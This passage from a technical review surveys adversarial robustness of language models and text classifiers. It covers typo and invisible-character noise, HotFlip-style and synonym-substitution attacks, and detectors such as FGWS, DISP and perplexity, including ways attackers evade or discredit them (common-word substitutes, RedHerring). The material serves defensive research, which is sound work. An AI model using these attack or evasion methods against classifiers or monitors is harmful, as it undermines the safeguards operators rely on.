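The tokens pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a vector for every token, called its hidden state, partly through attention heads that bring in information from other tokens. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether the layers put split words back together. They gave three models correctly spelled quiz questions with every letter as a separate token. At each layer $\ell$ they compared the hidden states with the model's own vectors for whole tokens and computed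 a recovery score:

$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|T \cap P^{(\ell)}|}{|T|}$$

$T$ is the set of tokens in the normal version of the question, and $P^{(\ell)}$ contains the five best matches at every position. The table shows results, in percent, for a set of easy science questions.

| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, single letters | Highest recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8 | 93.3 | 96.8 |
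| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 93.3 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6 | 52.8 | 69.9 |

Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy, so the number of tokens a model recovers is a poor guide to how much accuracy it keeps. The timing of recovery seems to matter more. Gemma recovered most tokens in its early layers, while Llama recovered only about a quarter of them early and most of the rest much later. When Yang and colleagues subtracted the recovered words from the hidden states, accuracy dropped sharply if they started in an early layer but changed little if they started in later ones. Blocking attention between letters of the same word in the early layers also lowered recovery and accuracy.

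Those questions contained no misspellings, so every letter the models needed was present. Tsuji and colleagues studied typos and separated their effect from the effect of splitting a word into several tokens. They compared "you/neg" with "y/oung", which is spelled correctly but has the same number of tokens, and looked for neurons that responded more strongly to the typo than to either the correctly spelled split word or the normal unsplit one.

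The models had to name a word from its dictionary definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". The experiment used only definitions that each model answered correctly without typos, with a random letter or digit then inserted into the most influential word. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, 93% with 9 billion and 95% with 27 billion. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons most specific to typos lowered these figures to 73%, 90% and 91%.

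Switching off the same neurons lowered accuracy on clean definitions by at least as much, to 84%, 93% and 96%. These neurons clearly contribute to ordinary reading too, so the experiment is weak evidence that any neurons are dedicated to repairing typos. Gemma 2 had many of the switched-off neurons in its early layers, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had many in their late layers, and all three had many in the middle layers, where models combine information from a wider stretch of text.

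Models acquire some of this tolerance during training. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, measured how far typos moved the hidden state at the end of a programming prompt over the course of OLMo-2-7B's training. The average shift shrank in every layer they plotted except the last, where it grew. Splitting correctly spelled text into tokens in unusual ways produced the same pattern. Only a rescaling step separates the last layer from the one before it, so that growth is hard to interpret.

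### From hidden states to output probabilities

To measure how noise affects a model's predictions, Tao and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities after clean text, $P$, with those after noisy text, $Q$. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

$KL$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how one set of probabilities differs from another. The result is zero when the two sets are identical and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. In a group of models the researchers later retrained, replacing 10% of characters gave an average of 0.30, and deleting 10% of words gave 0.17.

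Eighteen LLMs with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters also differed more from one another in their response to character noise. The tokenizer explains part of this. Among nine models that turn sentences into vectors, the spread under character noise was 14.2%, but only 5.6% among those sharing one particular tokenizer.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of noise on 300 Wikipedia passages. The table gives the results for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The first measure is the average negative log-probability per token (the logarithm of perplexity), which was 3.92 for clean text. The second is the share of the model's generated text that changed, measured by edit distance.

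| Noise | Neg. log-prob., 5% noise | Neg. log-prob., 30% noise | Output changed, 5% noise | Output changed, 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.10 | 7.21 | 54% | 88% |
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 7.19 | 51% | 80% |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 | 18% | 58% |
| Random words | 4.67 | 7.38 | 21% | 57% |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 | 13% | 42% |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 6.02 | 11% | 39% |

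Replacing 5% of characters alters more words than replacing 5% of words does, because it changes about 23% of five-letter words. Even so, a low rate of typos changed the output about as much as replacing 30% of the words did.

To see how far the noise changed the hidden states, Chan and colleagues used centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

$$\text{CKA}(A,\tilde{A}) = \frac{\lVert A_c^\top \tilde{A}_c \rVert_F^2}{\lVert A_c^\top A_c \rVert_F \, \lVert \tilde{A}_c^\top \tilde{A}_c \rVert_F}$$

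$A$ and $\tilde{A}$ hold the hidden states for the clean and noisy text, with one row per token. The subscript $c$ means each column's average has been subtracted, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Random characters and typos gave the lowest similarity. Some of the low similarity may reflect misaligned rows, because CKA compares the texts row by row, and a word that splits into extra tokens shifts every row after it.

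The same problem limits the study's findings about attention heads. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Under noise, heads that did this more strongly tended to spread their attention more widely, but the correlation was only 0.27 for random characters and 0.31 for typos. The researchers also replaced individual heads' outputs with their values on clean text to see which heads restored the model's predictions. Heads that tend to copy tokens restored the most. This test needs clean and noisy texts with matching token positions, so it covered only random tokens and shuffling and does not show which heads carry the damage from a misspelling.

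### What choosing the edits adds

To measure how much an attack's search adds to the effect of noise, Chan and colleagues used a version of HotFlip that replaces whole tokens:

1. Select random positions in the text.
2. At each position, use the model's gradients to list the 50 replacement tokens expected to do the most harm.
3. Try all 50 and keep the one that most raises the negative log-probability, or keep the original token if none raises it.
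4. For comparison, put a random token at every position that the attack changed.

Both versions therefore have the same number of edits in the same places. The table shows the average negative log-probability per token.

| Model | Random, 5% | Chosen, 5% | Random, 30% | Chosen, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 | 5.38 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.54 | 5.07 | 8.41 | 9.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.38 | 5.03 | 8.35 | 10.68 |
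| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 4.89 | 8.29 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.22 | 4.81 | 8.87 | 10.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 8.61 | 9.80 |

Chosen tokens did more harm than random tokens in every case. The smallest GPT-2 scores 3.92 on clean text. At the 5% rate, random tokens added 0.89 to that score and chosen tokens added 1.46, so the choice of token accounts for about 39% of the attack's total effect. At the 30% rate, it accounts for about 35%. The rest comes from putting any wrong token in those places. In the same model at the 30% rate, chosen tokens also moved the hidden states further from their clean values than random tokens did.

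Testing several candidates at each position mattered more than the gradients' top-ranked choice. With only one candidate per position, the attack on GPT-2 reached 8.91 at the 30% rate, not far above the 8.52 from random tokens.

These figures probably understate what a full attack gains from searching, because the positions in both versions were chosen at random rather than for their influence. But the experiment replaced tokens rather than letters, so it does not directly measure the benefit of choosing letters.

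### Typos in twelve languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested how much ordinary typing mistakes lower models' accuracy. They built MulTypo, a program that imitates typing mistakes in twelve languages. It puts more errors in longer words and later letters, never changes the first letter, substitutes neighbouring keys, and swaps letters only if different hands type them. It also skips numbers, so a wrong answer in mathematics can't be due to a changed quantity. English readers judged an average of 10 of its 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 from a naive version that ignores the keyboard.

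The next table shows how Gemma-3-4B scored on school mathematics with each kind of typo. The rate is the number of typos divided by the number of words.

| Source of typos | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| Wikipedia edits | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 |
| MulTypo | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |

The choice of typos mattered far less when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a 40% typo rate, the model scored 48.8 with naive typos and 49.3 with MulTypo.

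Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because similar ones occur in their training data. The Wikipedia results complicate this explanation, because those typos come from people's actual edits yet did more damage than MulTypo's on all five tasks at the 70% rate. Some of the Wikipedia typos replace a word with another that has a different meaning, which may account for part of the gap. MulTypo's typos may also be easier for models to handle because they preserve the first letter.

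The effect of typos on scores varied by language across 18 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. At a 10% typo rate, the Gemma models' average score fell by 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali but rose slightly in English. The Qwen models' average score fell by 17.5% in Bengali and 5.6% in English. Their scores fell less in French, German, Russian and Arabic than in English.

Typos lowered scores less in larger Gemma models, by 9.9% for the smallest and 3.7% for the largest. Qwen models showed no such trend. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores but did not make them more resistant to typos.

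### Noise after every letter

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tried a much heavier disturbance, meant to discourage cheating in online exams, in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. They inserted one to three invisible Unicode characters after every visible character, so a person saw a normal question but an LLM received "the" as at least six tokens. The table shows percent accuracy on school mathematics problems. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before answering.

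| Model | Clean | One per character | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Splitting words into letters explains little of this loss. Llama-3.1-70B still scored 88.3% when the researchers gave it single letters without the invisible characters. Qwen3-32B fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, although the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

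Some models rewrote the text to recover it. With one invisible character per letter and thinking switched off, Qwen3-30B did this in 67.3% of its answers. It solved 93% of the problems it rewrote correctly, 28% of those it rewrote with errors, and 33% of those it did not rewrite. Telling it to remove the meaningless characters before solving the problem raised its overall accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing it one worked example raised it to 78.8%.

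The model wrote its clean versions in whole words rather than copying them letter by letter. Its accuracy also fell as the noisy text got longer, even when the added text was irrelevant to the problem. Zhuo and colleagues take this as a sign that the layers gradually filter out the noise, since a fixed rule such as skipping every second character would work at any length. An operator can avoid the problem by deleting the invisible characters before the text reaches the model.

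Partly broken words can be harder for a model to read than completely broken ones. Inserting a visible "A" after every character reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy to 3.2%, but inserting two "A"s each time did less harm. The tokenizer had merged single "A"s with neighbouring letters into misleading tokens, and the anomaly disappeared when the researchers forced every character into its own token. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a task that requires finding exact passages. Scores fell as more words were broken into pieces, then partly recovered when nearly all words were broken. The paper proposes that models switch from reading words to reading characters and do worst in between.

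### Scrambled words

Sperduti and Moreo asked whether a model could learn language from scrambled words. They trained small versions of BERT on Wikipedia with the inner letters of each word in alphabetical order, so that "because" became "bacesue". After equal training, the scrambled-text model averaged 67.5 on a set of language tasks, compared with 71.2 for a model trained on normal text. Four times as much training raised its average to 70.9. A model trained with all letters sorted, including the first and last, stayed at about 69.4 however long it trained.

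Sorting the inner letters gives each word one fixed new spelling, so the model can learn "bacesue" like any other word. The experiment shows that discarding the order of those letters loses little information, but not that a model can read a scramble it has never seen. As evidence for that, Sperduti and Moreo cite a 2023 study in which Cao and colleagues found GPT-4 highly resilient to heavily scrambled text.

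### Which findings from 2019 still hold

Pruthi and colleagues found that a single misspelling, chosen by exhaustive search, could roughly halve BERT's accuracy on film reviews. Tsuji and colleagues lowered Gemma 2's scores by only 5 to 14 points when they put typos into influential words, but they chose the letters and their positions within each word at random. None of the typo experiments described here repeated the exhaustive search on an LLM, so they do not show that LLMs resist misspellings chosen this way.

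The advantage of chosen edits over random ones does hold in the matched comparison, though its largest models have only about 1.5 billion parameters.

In 2019, Pruthi and colleagues found character-level classifiers the easiest to mislead, but Tao and colleagues found a character-level model, CANINE, the most resistant to random noise. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its performance at judging sentence similarity, while three word-piece models kept 49% to 55%. The two results are compatible because a changed character alters only one of CANINE's tokens, which limits the average damage but not necessarily the worst case.

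Training on misspelled text also looks more useful than it did in 2019, at least against random noise. Tao and colleagues found that such training improved Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at classifying sentiment by 19% when 30% of characters were wrong, with no loss on clean text. They did not test misspellings chosen by an attacker, and the same approach failed against those in 2019.

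## Rare words as a trace of synonym substitution

Word-level attacks leave no misspellings to correct, because every substitute is a properly spelled word, but the substitutes tend to be rarer than the words they replace. Mozes and colleagues measured this difference in frequency, then built a detector that replaces rare words with common ones and checks whether the classifier's answer changes.

They attacked classifiers trained on two collections of film reviews, IMDb (long reviews) and SST-2 (single sentences). Two of their attacks, PWWS and the genetic attack, search for harmful substitutes. They also ran two simpler baselines. The random baseline replaces randomly chosen words with random WordNet synonyms. The prioritized baseline also chooses words at random, but uses the synonym that most changes the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

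### Measuring the drop

A few words make up much of any text, so averages of raw word counts mostly reflect those few. Mozes and colleagues therefore used $\phi(w)$, the natural logarithm of the number of times the word $w$ appears in the classifier's training set. Averaging these logarithms is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the counts, and a difference of 1 means a count about 2.7 times as large.

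The table shows mean log frequencies in attacks on RoBERTa. The "seen" columns leave out substitutes that never occur in the training set.

| Attack | IMDb, replaced | IMDb, substitutes | IMDb, seen | SST-2, replaced | SST-2, substitutes | SST-2, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Prioritized | 7.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
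| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

On IMDb, PWWS lowered the mean log frequency from 6.9 to 4.4. Since $e^{2.5}$ is about 12, the geometric mean fell twelvefold, from about 990 occurrences to about 81. The drop is still nearly sevenfold when words that never occur in the training set are excluded. The averages are consistent with these unseen words being given a log frequency of zero, in which case they would make up roughly an eighth of PWWS's substitutes on IMDb and just over a quarter on SST-2.

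Cohen's $d$ expresses such a difference relative to how much the values vary:

$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{s}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two means and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is a moderate effect and 0.8 a large one. For PWWS on IMDb, $d$ is 1.0. If both sets of log frequencies were normally distributed, a randomly chosen replaced word would be more common than a randomly chosen substitute about 76% of the time. The two sets overlap a good deal, so one rare word is weak evidence of an attack.

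The Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another:

$$BF_{10} = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid H_1)}{p(\text{data} \mid H_0)}$$

$H_1$ is the hypothesis that replaced words and their substitutes differ in frequency, and $H_0$ is that they don't. A Bayes factor above 100 counts as extreme evidence for $H_1$, and every comparison gave more than $10^{55}$. But a huge Bayes factor does not imply a large difference. The lowest one came from the genetic attack on SST-2 with unseen words left out, where the effect size $d$ was only 0.4.

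### Why random synonyms are rare too

Random substitution, which involves no search, produced the largest drop in word frequency on IMDb, 4.2 log units or about 67-fold. This fits the earlier point that synonym lists alone are enough to make substitutes rare. Search-based attacks replaced words that were less common to begin with, and their substitutes were on average less rare than the random ones.

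The prioritized baseline differs from the random one only in how it picks the synonym, so it gives a cleaner test of whether rare words do more harm. Against RoBERTa on IMDb, the most harmful synonyms were about as rare as random ones. Against an LSTM, a recurrent network trained mainly on the reviews, they were rarer, with a mean log frequency of 2.8 compared with 3.5 for random synonyms. The gap was wider among substitutes seen in training, 3.2 compared with 4.4. The two models probably differ because RoBERTa was first trained on a great deal of other text, where words that are rare in the reviews can be common.

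Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, tested the effect of rarity directly. They made random substitutions in IMDb reviews to produce two versions of each review, one with a lower average word frequency and one with a higher average. Models were less accurate on the lower-frequency versions. A convolutional network was about as confident in the right answer on the higher-frequency versions as on the originals.

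Their measure also covers sequences of words. If a text contains $m$ sequences of $n$ neighbouring words, their average frequency is

$$\Phi_n = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m}{m}$$

where $c_j$ is the number of times that sequence $j$ occurs in the training set, with no logarithm taken. Across six word-level attacks, three models and two datasets, 91.3% of attacked texts had a lower average word frequency than the original, and 93.5% had a lower average frequency of word pairs. Pairs reveal some swaps that single words do not. In one example, "stunning" replaced "impressed" in the phrase "will be impressed by". "Stunning" was the more common word in the training set, with 22 uses to 6, but neither of the pairs it formed with its neighbours had ever occurred there.

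For four-word sequences, the share fell to 72.6%, mostly because many of the original sequences did not appear in the training set, so their frequency could not decrease.

Lu and colleagues also used frequency to train classifiers that better resist attacks. During training they replaced each word with a weighted blend of its synonyms. One version gave more weight to the synonyms that were most harmful according to the model's gradients, and another to those that formed rarer word pairs. The two versions protected the models about equally well. On IMDb, average accuracy under attack rose from 10.7% with ordinary training to 68.2% with gradients and 69.3% with word pairs. On a news dataset, it rose from 59.1% to 86.1% and 85.5% respectively.

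Together, these experiments suggest that substitutes are rare mainly because of where attacks get their words, and that this rarity helps some attacks succeed. If so, the trace should weaken when attacks get their words from a different source.

### Putting common words back

The detector of Mozes and colleagues is called frequency-guided word substitution, or FGWS. It works as follows:

1. Mark every word whose log frequency is below a threshold $\delta$.
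2. For each marked word, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in GloVe, a public collection of word vectors.
3. Replace the marked word with the most frequent of these candidates, provided that the candidate is more frequent than the marked word.
4. Run the classifier on the original text $X$ and the changed text $X'$. Flag the text if

$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma$$

where $y$ is the label that the classifier gave to $X$, $f(X)_y$ is its probability, and $\gamma$ is the largest drop the detector tolerates.

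Step 4 matters because ordinary writers use rare words too. A rare word raises an alarm only if the classifier's answer depends on it.

Mozes and colleagues chose $\delta$ by testing the detector on texts attacked with the prioritized baseline, then set $\gamma$ so that the detector flagged at most 10% of ordinary validation texts. FGWS needs no training of its own, but choosing $\delta$ this way requires some attacked texts.

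In the romantic comedy example from the first section, FGWS replaces "impertinent" with "smart" and "odoriferous" with "sweet". The probability of the negative label then falls from 56.3% to about 0.1%, a drop far above any likely threshold. For example, *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) used a $\gamma$ of five points with the same detector.

FGWS can restore a model's original prediction without recovering the original word. When the genetic attack changed "first good then bothersome" to "first good then galling", RoBERTa's prediction switched from negative to positive. FGWS replaced "galling" with "annoying", and the prediction returned to negative.

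Replacing only unseen words works much less well than FGWS. Mozes and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network, swapping each unseen word for a random related word from the training vocabulary. Against PWWS on IMDb, the F1 score was 45.4%, compared with 83.9% for FGWS. Much of the useful evidence was therefore in words that occurred in the training set, but rarely. The simpler method did slightly better than FGWS against random substitutions on SST-2, where about half of the substitutes appear to be unseen.

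### Comparison with a learned detector

*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes DISP, a system that learns from examples to detect which tokens an attack has changed. One BERT-based model labels each token as changed or unchanged, based on the surrounding text. A second hides each suspect token, predicts a vector for the missing word from the two tokens on either side, and inserts the word with the nearest vector.

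DISP is trained on both letter edits and word replacements, but it is much worse at finding the replacements, which are the kind of edit that FGWS targets. On SST-2 it found 89% of the tokens with an inserted letter, and 97% of the tokens it marked had been altered. When the attack replaced a word with one of its ten nearest neighbours in a vector space, DISP found 55% of the replacements, with a precision of 48%. On IMDb it found about 20% of these replacements, with a precision of about 20%.

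Mozes and colleagues compared DISP and FGWS on attacks against RoBERTa. The table shows true positive rates in percent. False positive rates were about 9% for both detectors on IMDb. On SST-2 they were 11.9% for DISP and 11.4% for FGWS.

| Attack | IMDb, DISP | IMDb, FGWS | SST-2, DISP | SST-2, FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.6 | 83.5 | 66.2 | 61.3 |
| Prioritized | 87.8 | 92.0 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
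| Genetic | 70.4 | 81.5 | 57.2 | 57.0 |
| PWWS | 66.2 | 76.4 | 59.6 | 65.6 |

FGWS caught more attacks than DISP in every test on IMDb. On SST-2, it caught fewer random substitutions than DISP, and both had an F1 score of 67.7% against the genetic attack.

DISP and FGWS can also repair a text, and FGWS did this better in all eight tests. The PWWS attack lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDb to 41.0%. Repairing the texts before classifying them raised it to 68.7% with DISP and 75.4% with FGWS.

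A later comparison is less favourable to FGWS. Gao, Dou and colleagues tested both detectors on BERT in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (2023). FGWS was more accurate on IMDb, but on AG News, a set of news texts sorted into four topics, its F1 score against PWWS was only 70.6%, compared with 86.6% for DISP. With the same kind of classifier, dataset and attack, Yoo and colleagues reported 90.6% for FGWS, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reported 88.5% in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025). The choice of thresholds may explain some of the gap between these scores and Gao's, but the gap makes the ranking on AG News uncertain.

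### False alarms, misses and clean text

FGWS raises false alarms when an ordinary text contains many names or unusual words. One unattacked SST-2 sentence mentions "a tony hawk skating video" set to "jersey shore techno". FGWS changed "tony" to "kevin", "hawk" to "pitch", "shore" to "sea" and "techno" to "music", which switched the label from negative to positive, so it flagged the sentence. In an IMDb review it replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree", giving "i disagree recommend this dvd", which helped turn a clearly positive review into a borderline negative one. Words that are close together in a vector space often have related rather than equivalent meanings.

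FGWS can miss a substitution when the substitute is fairly common. The genetic attack changed the label of one review by replacing "old" with "ancient" in "the same old killings". "Ancient" is about twenty times rarer than "old" in the training set but still appears there about 160 times, so FGWS did not replace it and the label remained wrong.

These mistakes have little effect on average accuracy. When Mozes and colleagues applied the replacements to every ordinary text, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.2 points on IMDb and 1.8 points on SST-2. The largest loss across all three kinds of classifier was 2.9 points. If an operator uses FGWS only to flag texts and leaves the classifier's input unchanged, accuracy doesn't fall, but every false alarm still needs attention. At false positive rates of 1% and 5%, FGWS caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of attacks on IMDb, and between 31.7% and 67.2% on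 SST-2.

### Misspellings and failed attacks

FGWS does not cover character-level attacks, even though the misspellings they produce are extremely rare. A string such as "aateurish" normally has a count of zero, so the first step marks it, but the next step fails because a synonym dictionary has no entry for it. Zhang and colleagues therefore left FGWS out of their tests on TextBugger and DeepWordBug. DISP and spelling correctors are better suited to these attacks.

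FGWS is also worse at detecting failed attacks. When Gao and colleagues included attacked texts that had not changed BERT's answer, the accuracy of FGWS against PWWS fell from 82.5% to 69.3% on SST-2 and from 77.5% to 63.5% on IMDb. FGWS detects attacks by checking whether the classifier becomes less confident in its label when common words replace rare ones, but after a failed attack the label is still the original one, and restoring common words usually makes the classifier more confident in it. Such texts aren't adversarial examples under the usual definition, but an operator might still want to know about the attempt.

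### Attacks that keep to common words

An attacker who knows about FGWS could use only substitutes that are as common as the words they replace. Mozes and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found the attacks substantially less effective, because fewer substitutes were available. They give no figures, and they leave open whether FGWS would detect the attacks that still succeed.

Yoo and colleagues provide indirect evidence by testing FGWS on attacks that choose words differently. BAE uses BERT to find words that fit the context instead of looking up synonyms, and a modified version of TextFooler has stricter requirements for similar meaning. The table gives the percentage of attacks on BERT that FGWS detected at a false positive rate of 10%.

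| Attack | IMDb | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 88.2 | 91.0 | 79.9 |
| TextFooler | 84.6 | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| TextFooler, stricter | 72.6 | 63.8 | – |
| BAE | 62.1 | 64.3 | 34.7 |

Detection was best for PWWS, which takes its substitutes from WordNet, and worst or nearly worst for BAE, which takes them from BERT. This is the expected pattern if the trace comes from the source of the words, because BERT tends to suggest ordinary words for a gap in a sentence. On SST-2, the AUC for BAE was 60.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. These figures may overstate how well FGWS works, since Yoo and colleagues adjusted its frequency threshold separately for each attack.

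Attackers who use the stricter TextFooler succeed less often. It produced only about 80 successful texts from some 1,700 SST-2 sentences, too few for a test.

BERT-Attack, which also gets its words from BERT, left a similarly weak trace in the tests by Gao and colleagues. FGWS was 70.3% accurate against it on SST-2, compared with 82.5% against PWWS. It did about as poorly against TextFooler, at 70.2%, so words proposed by a language model aren't the only ones that are hard to detect by frequency. BAE and BERT-Attack use BERT only to fill gaps, so the results may not carry over to a large language model that rewrites whole sentences.

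Attacks that keep substituting words after fooling the classifier, without regard to word frequency, leave a stronger trace. Yoo and colleagues also modified TextFooler and PWWS to continue until the classifier was more confident in its wrong prediction, in order to evade a detector based on the classifier's internal features. These modified attacks change more words, and the AUC of FGWS against TextFooler on RoBERTa rose from 88.0% to 90.5% on IMDb.

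### Tests from 2025

Rusert tested FGWS against PWWS on fourteen combinations of dataset and classifier, with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary texts. The classifiers included T5, which generates its label as text. FGWS was between 81.8% and 91.5% accurate on thirteen of the combinations. It was only 63.0% accurate on SST-2 with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that classified just 55.7% of the ordinary sentences correctly. FGWS relies on changes in the classifier's confidence, which are not very informative when the classifier is close to guessing.

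Zhang and colleagues compared FGWS with newer detectors on IMDb and AG News, using four kinds of classifier. Averaged over the eight combinations of dataset and classifier, FGWS was 85.7% accurate against PWWS and 81.8% against TextFooler. Their own detector, which hides each word in turn and uses a language model to fill the gap, reached 93.8% and 95.7%. FGWS was ahead in only one of sixteen comparisons. However, it needs much less computation because it runs the classifier twice per text, while the basic version of their detector runs it three times per word and also needs a language model.

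FGWS is also easy to discredit. Rusert's attack, RedHerring, adds words to a text so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier still gives the correct answer. A moderator who keeps seeing alarms on correctly classified posts may stop trusting the detector. The attacker needs access to the scores of both the classifier and the detector. On IMDb, FGWS correctly passed 87% to 92% of ordinary reviews, depending on the classifier, but only 9% to 23% after the attack. Averaged over all datasets, its accuracy on these texts fell by 62 points, compared with 39 for each of the other two detectors tested.

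Overruling the detector when the classifier is very confident partly solves this problem, since most attacks that mislead a classifier also lower its confidence. With a threshold of about 90% confidence, FGWS's accuracy on the RedHerring versions of news texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, but its detection of PWWS fell from 96.8% to 88.9% because some of those attacks had left the classifier wrong with high confidence.

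## Improbable wording, as language models and readers judge it

A word-frequency check misses substitutes that are common enough on their own but do not fit the sentence, such as "stunning" in "will be stunning by". A language model's token probabilities depend on the surrounding words, and perplexity summarises those probabilities in one number.

### Perplexity before and after one substitution

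For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

If a model gave every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity would be 20. The table shows an invented example in which an attack replaces "sweet" with "odoriferous". To keep the calculation short, the example treats "odoriferous" as one token, although a real model would split it into several.

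| Token | Probability, original | Probability, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| sweet / odoriferous | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| and | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| playful | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| comedy | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The probabilities multiply to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ in the original and $10^{-11}$ in the attacked version. With five tokens, perplexity is the fifth root of the product's reciprocal, or about 22 before the attack and 158 after. The word "and" also becomes less probable, because the model now predicts it from a strange beginning.

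The same edit is much harder to detect in a longer text. It adds 9.9 to the sum of negative log-probabilities at any length, but perplexity depends on the average. The edit raises perplexity by about 86% in a text of 16 tokens, 25% in one of 44 tokens, and only 6% in one of 161 tokens. These are the median lengths Yoo and colleagues list for SST-2, AG News and IMDb. Two ordinary film reviews can easily differ by more than 6%, so the effect of a single odd word in a long review is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

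Windowed perplexity reduces this problem by averaging over short stretches and keeping the worst one:

$$S = \max_j \frac{1}{w}\sum_{t \in W_j} -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $W_j$ is the $j$-th window of $w$ tokens. In a window of ten tokens, the edit multiplies perplexity by about 2.7, however long the rest of the text is. A single unusual name can trigger an alarm when $w$ is very small, but a very large $w$ dilutes the edit again. Windows help most when the improbable tokens are close together, because an attack that scatters a dozen substitutions over a long review leaves only one or two in each window.

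### Attacks on classifiers

Two comparisons of detectors include whole-text perplexity, which Yoo and colleagues measured with GPT-2 and Yin and colleagues with a larger version of the same model. The table shows the AUC, in percent, that Yin and colleagues found for attacks on BERT. Yelp contains restaurant reviews, and in SNLI the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Attack | SST-2 | SNLI | Yelp | AG News |
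|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 72.4 | 78.0 | 79.3 | 91.1 |
| BAE | 66.2 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| TextBugger | 76.1 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 90.3 |
| Pruthi | 71.9 | 85.5 | 72.9 | 70.7 |

Yoo and colleagues obtained nearly the same AUC against TextFooler (73.1% on SST-2 and 91.0% on AG News), so the larger scoring model made no visible difference. Both models date from 2019, so these results don't show how well a current language model would do.

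An AUC in the seventies means that a detector misses many attacks at any tolerable rate of false alarms. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary texts, perplexity caught 76.1% of TextFooler's attacks on AG News but only 31.2% on SST-2. Yoo and colleagues conclude that perplexity differs on average between attacked and ordinary texts but isn't good enough to serve as a detector.

They also suggest that SST-2 is hard for every detector because its sentences are short. Length can't be the whole explanation, since IMDb reviews are nearly four times as long as AG News texts, yet the AUC for TextFooler on IMDb was only 76.9%. The style of the ordinary texts may matter too. News editors hold their writers to a common standard, so news items probably vary less in perplexity than film reviews by many amateurs, and an attacked news item probably stands out more.

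The rows for BAE and Pruthi show that this advantage depends on the attack. Perplexity detected BAE only slightly better on AG News than on SST-2, and detected Pruthi slightly worse. BAE picks words that BERT scores as likely in context, and Pruthi changes very few letters, so both may add too little improbability to stand out even against uniform prose. Neither study tested these explanations separately.

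Whether perplexity or word frequency is the better detector can also depend on the measure. Yoo and colleagues found that perplexity had a higher AUC than the frequency-based detector FGWS against TextFooler attacks on AG News, 91.0% compared with 84.2%. But at a false positive rate of 10%, FGWS caught more of the attacks, 82.4% compared with 75.7%. An operator who has already decided how many false alarms to accept should compare detectors at that rate.

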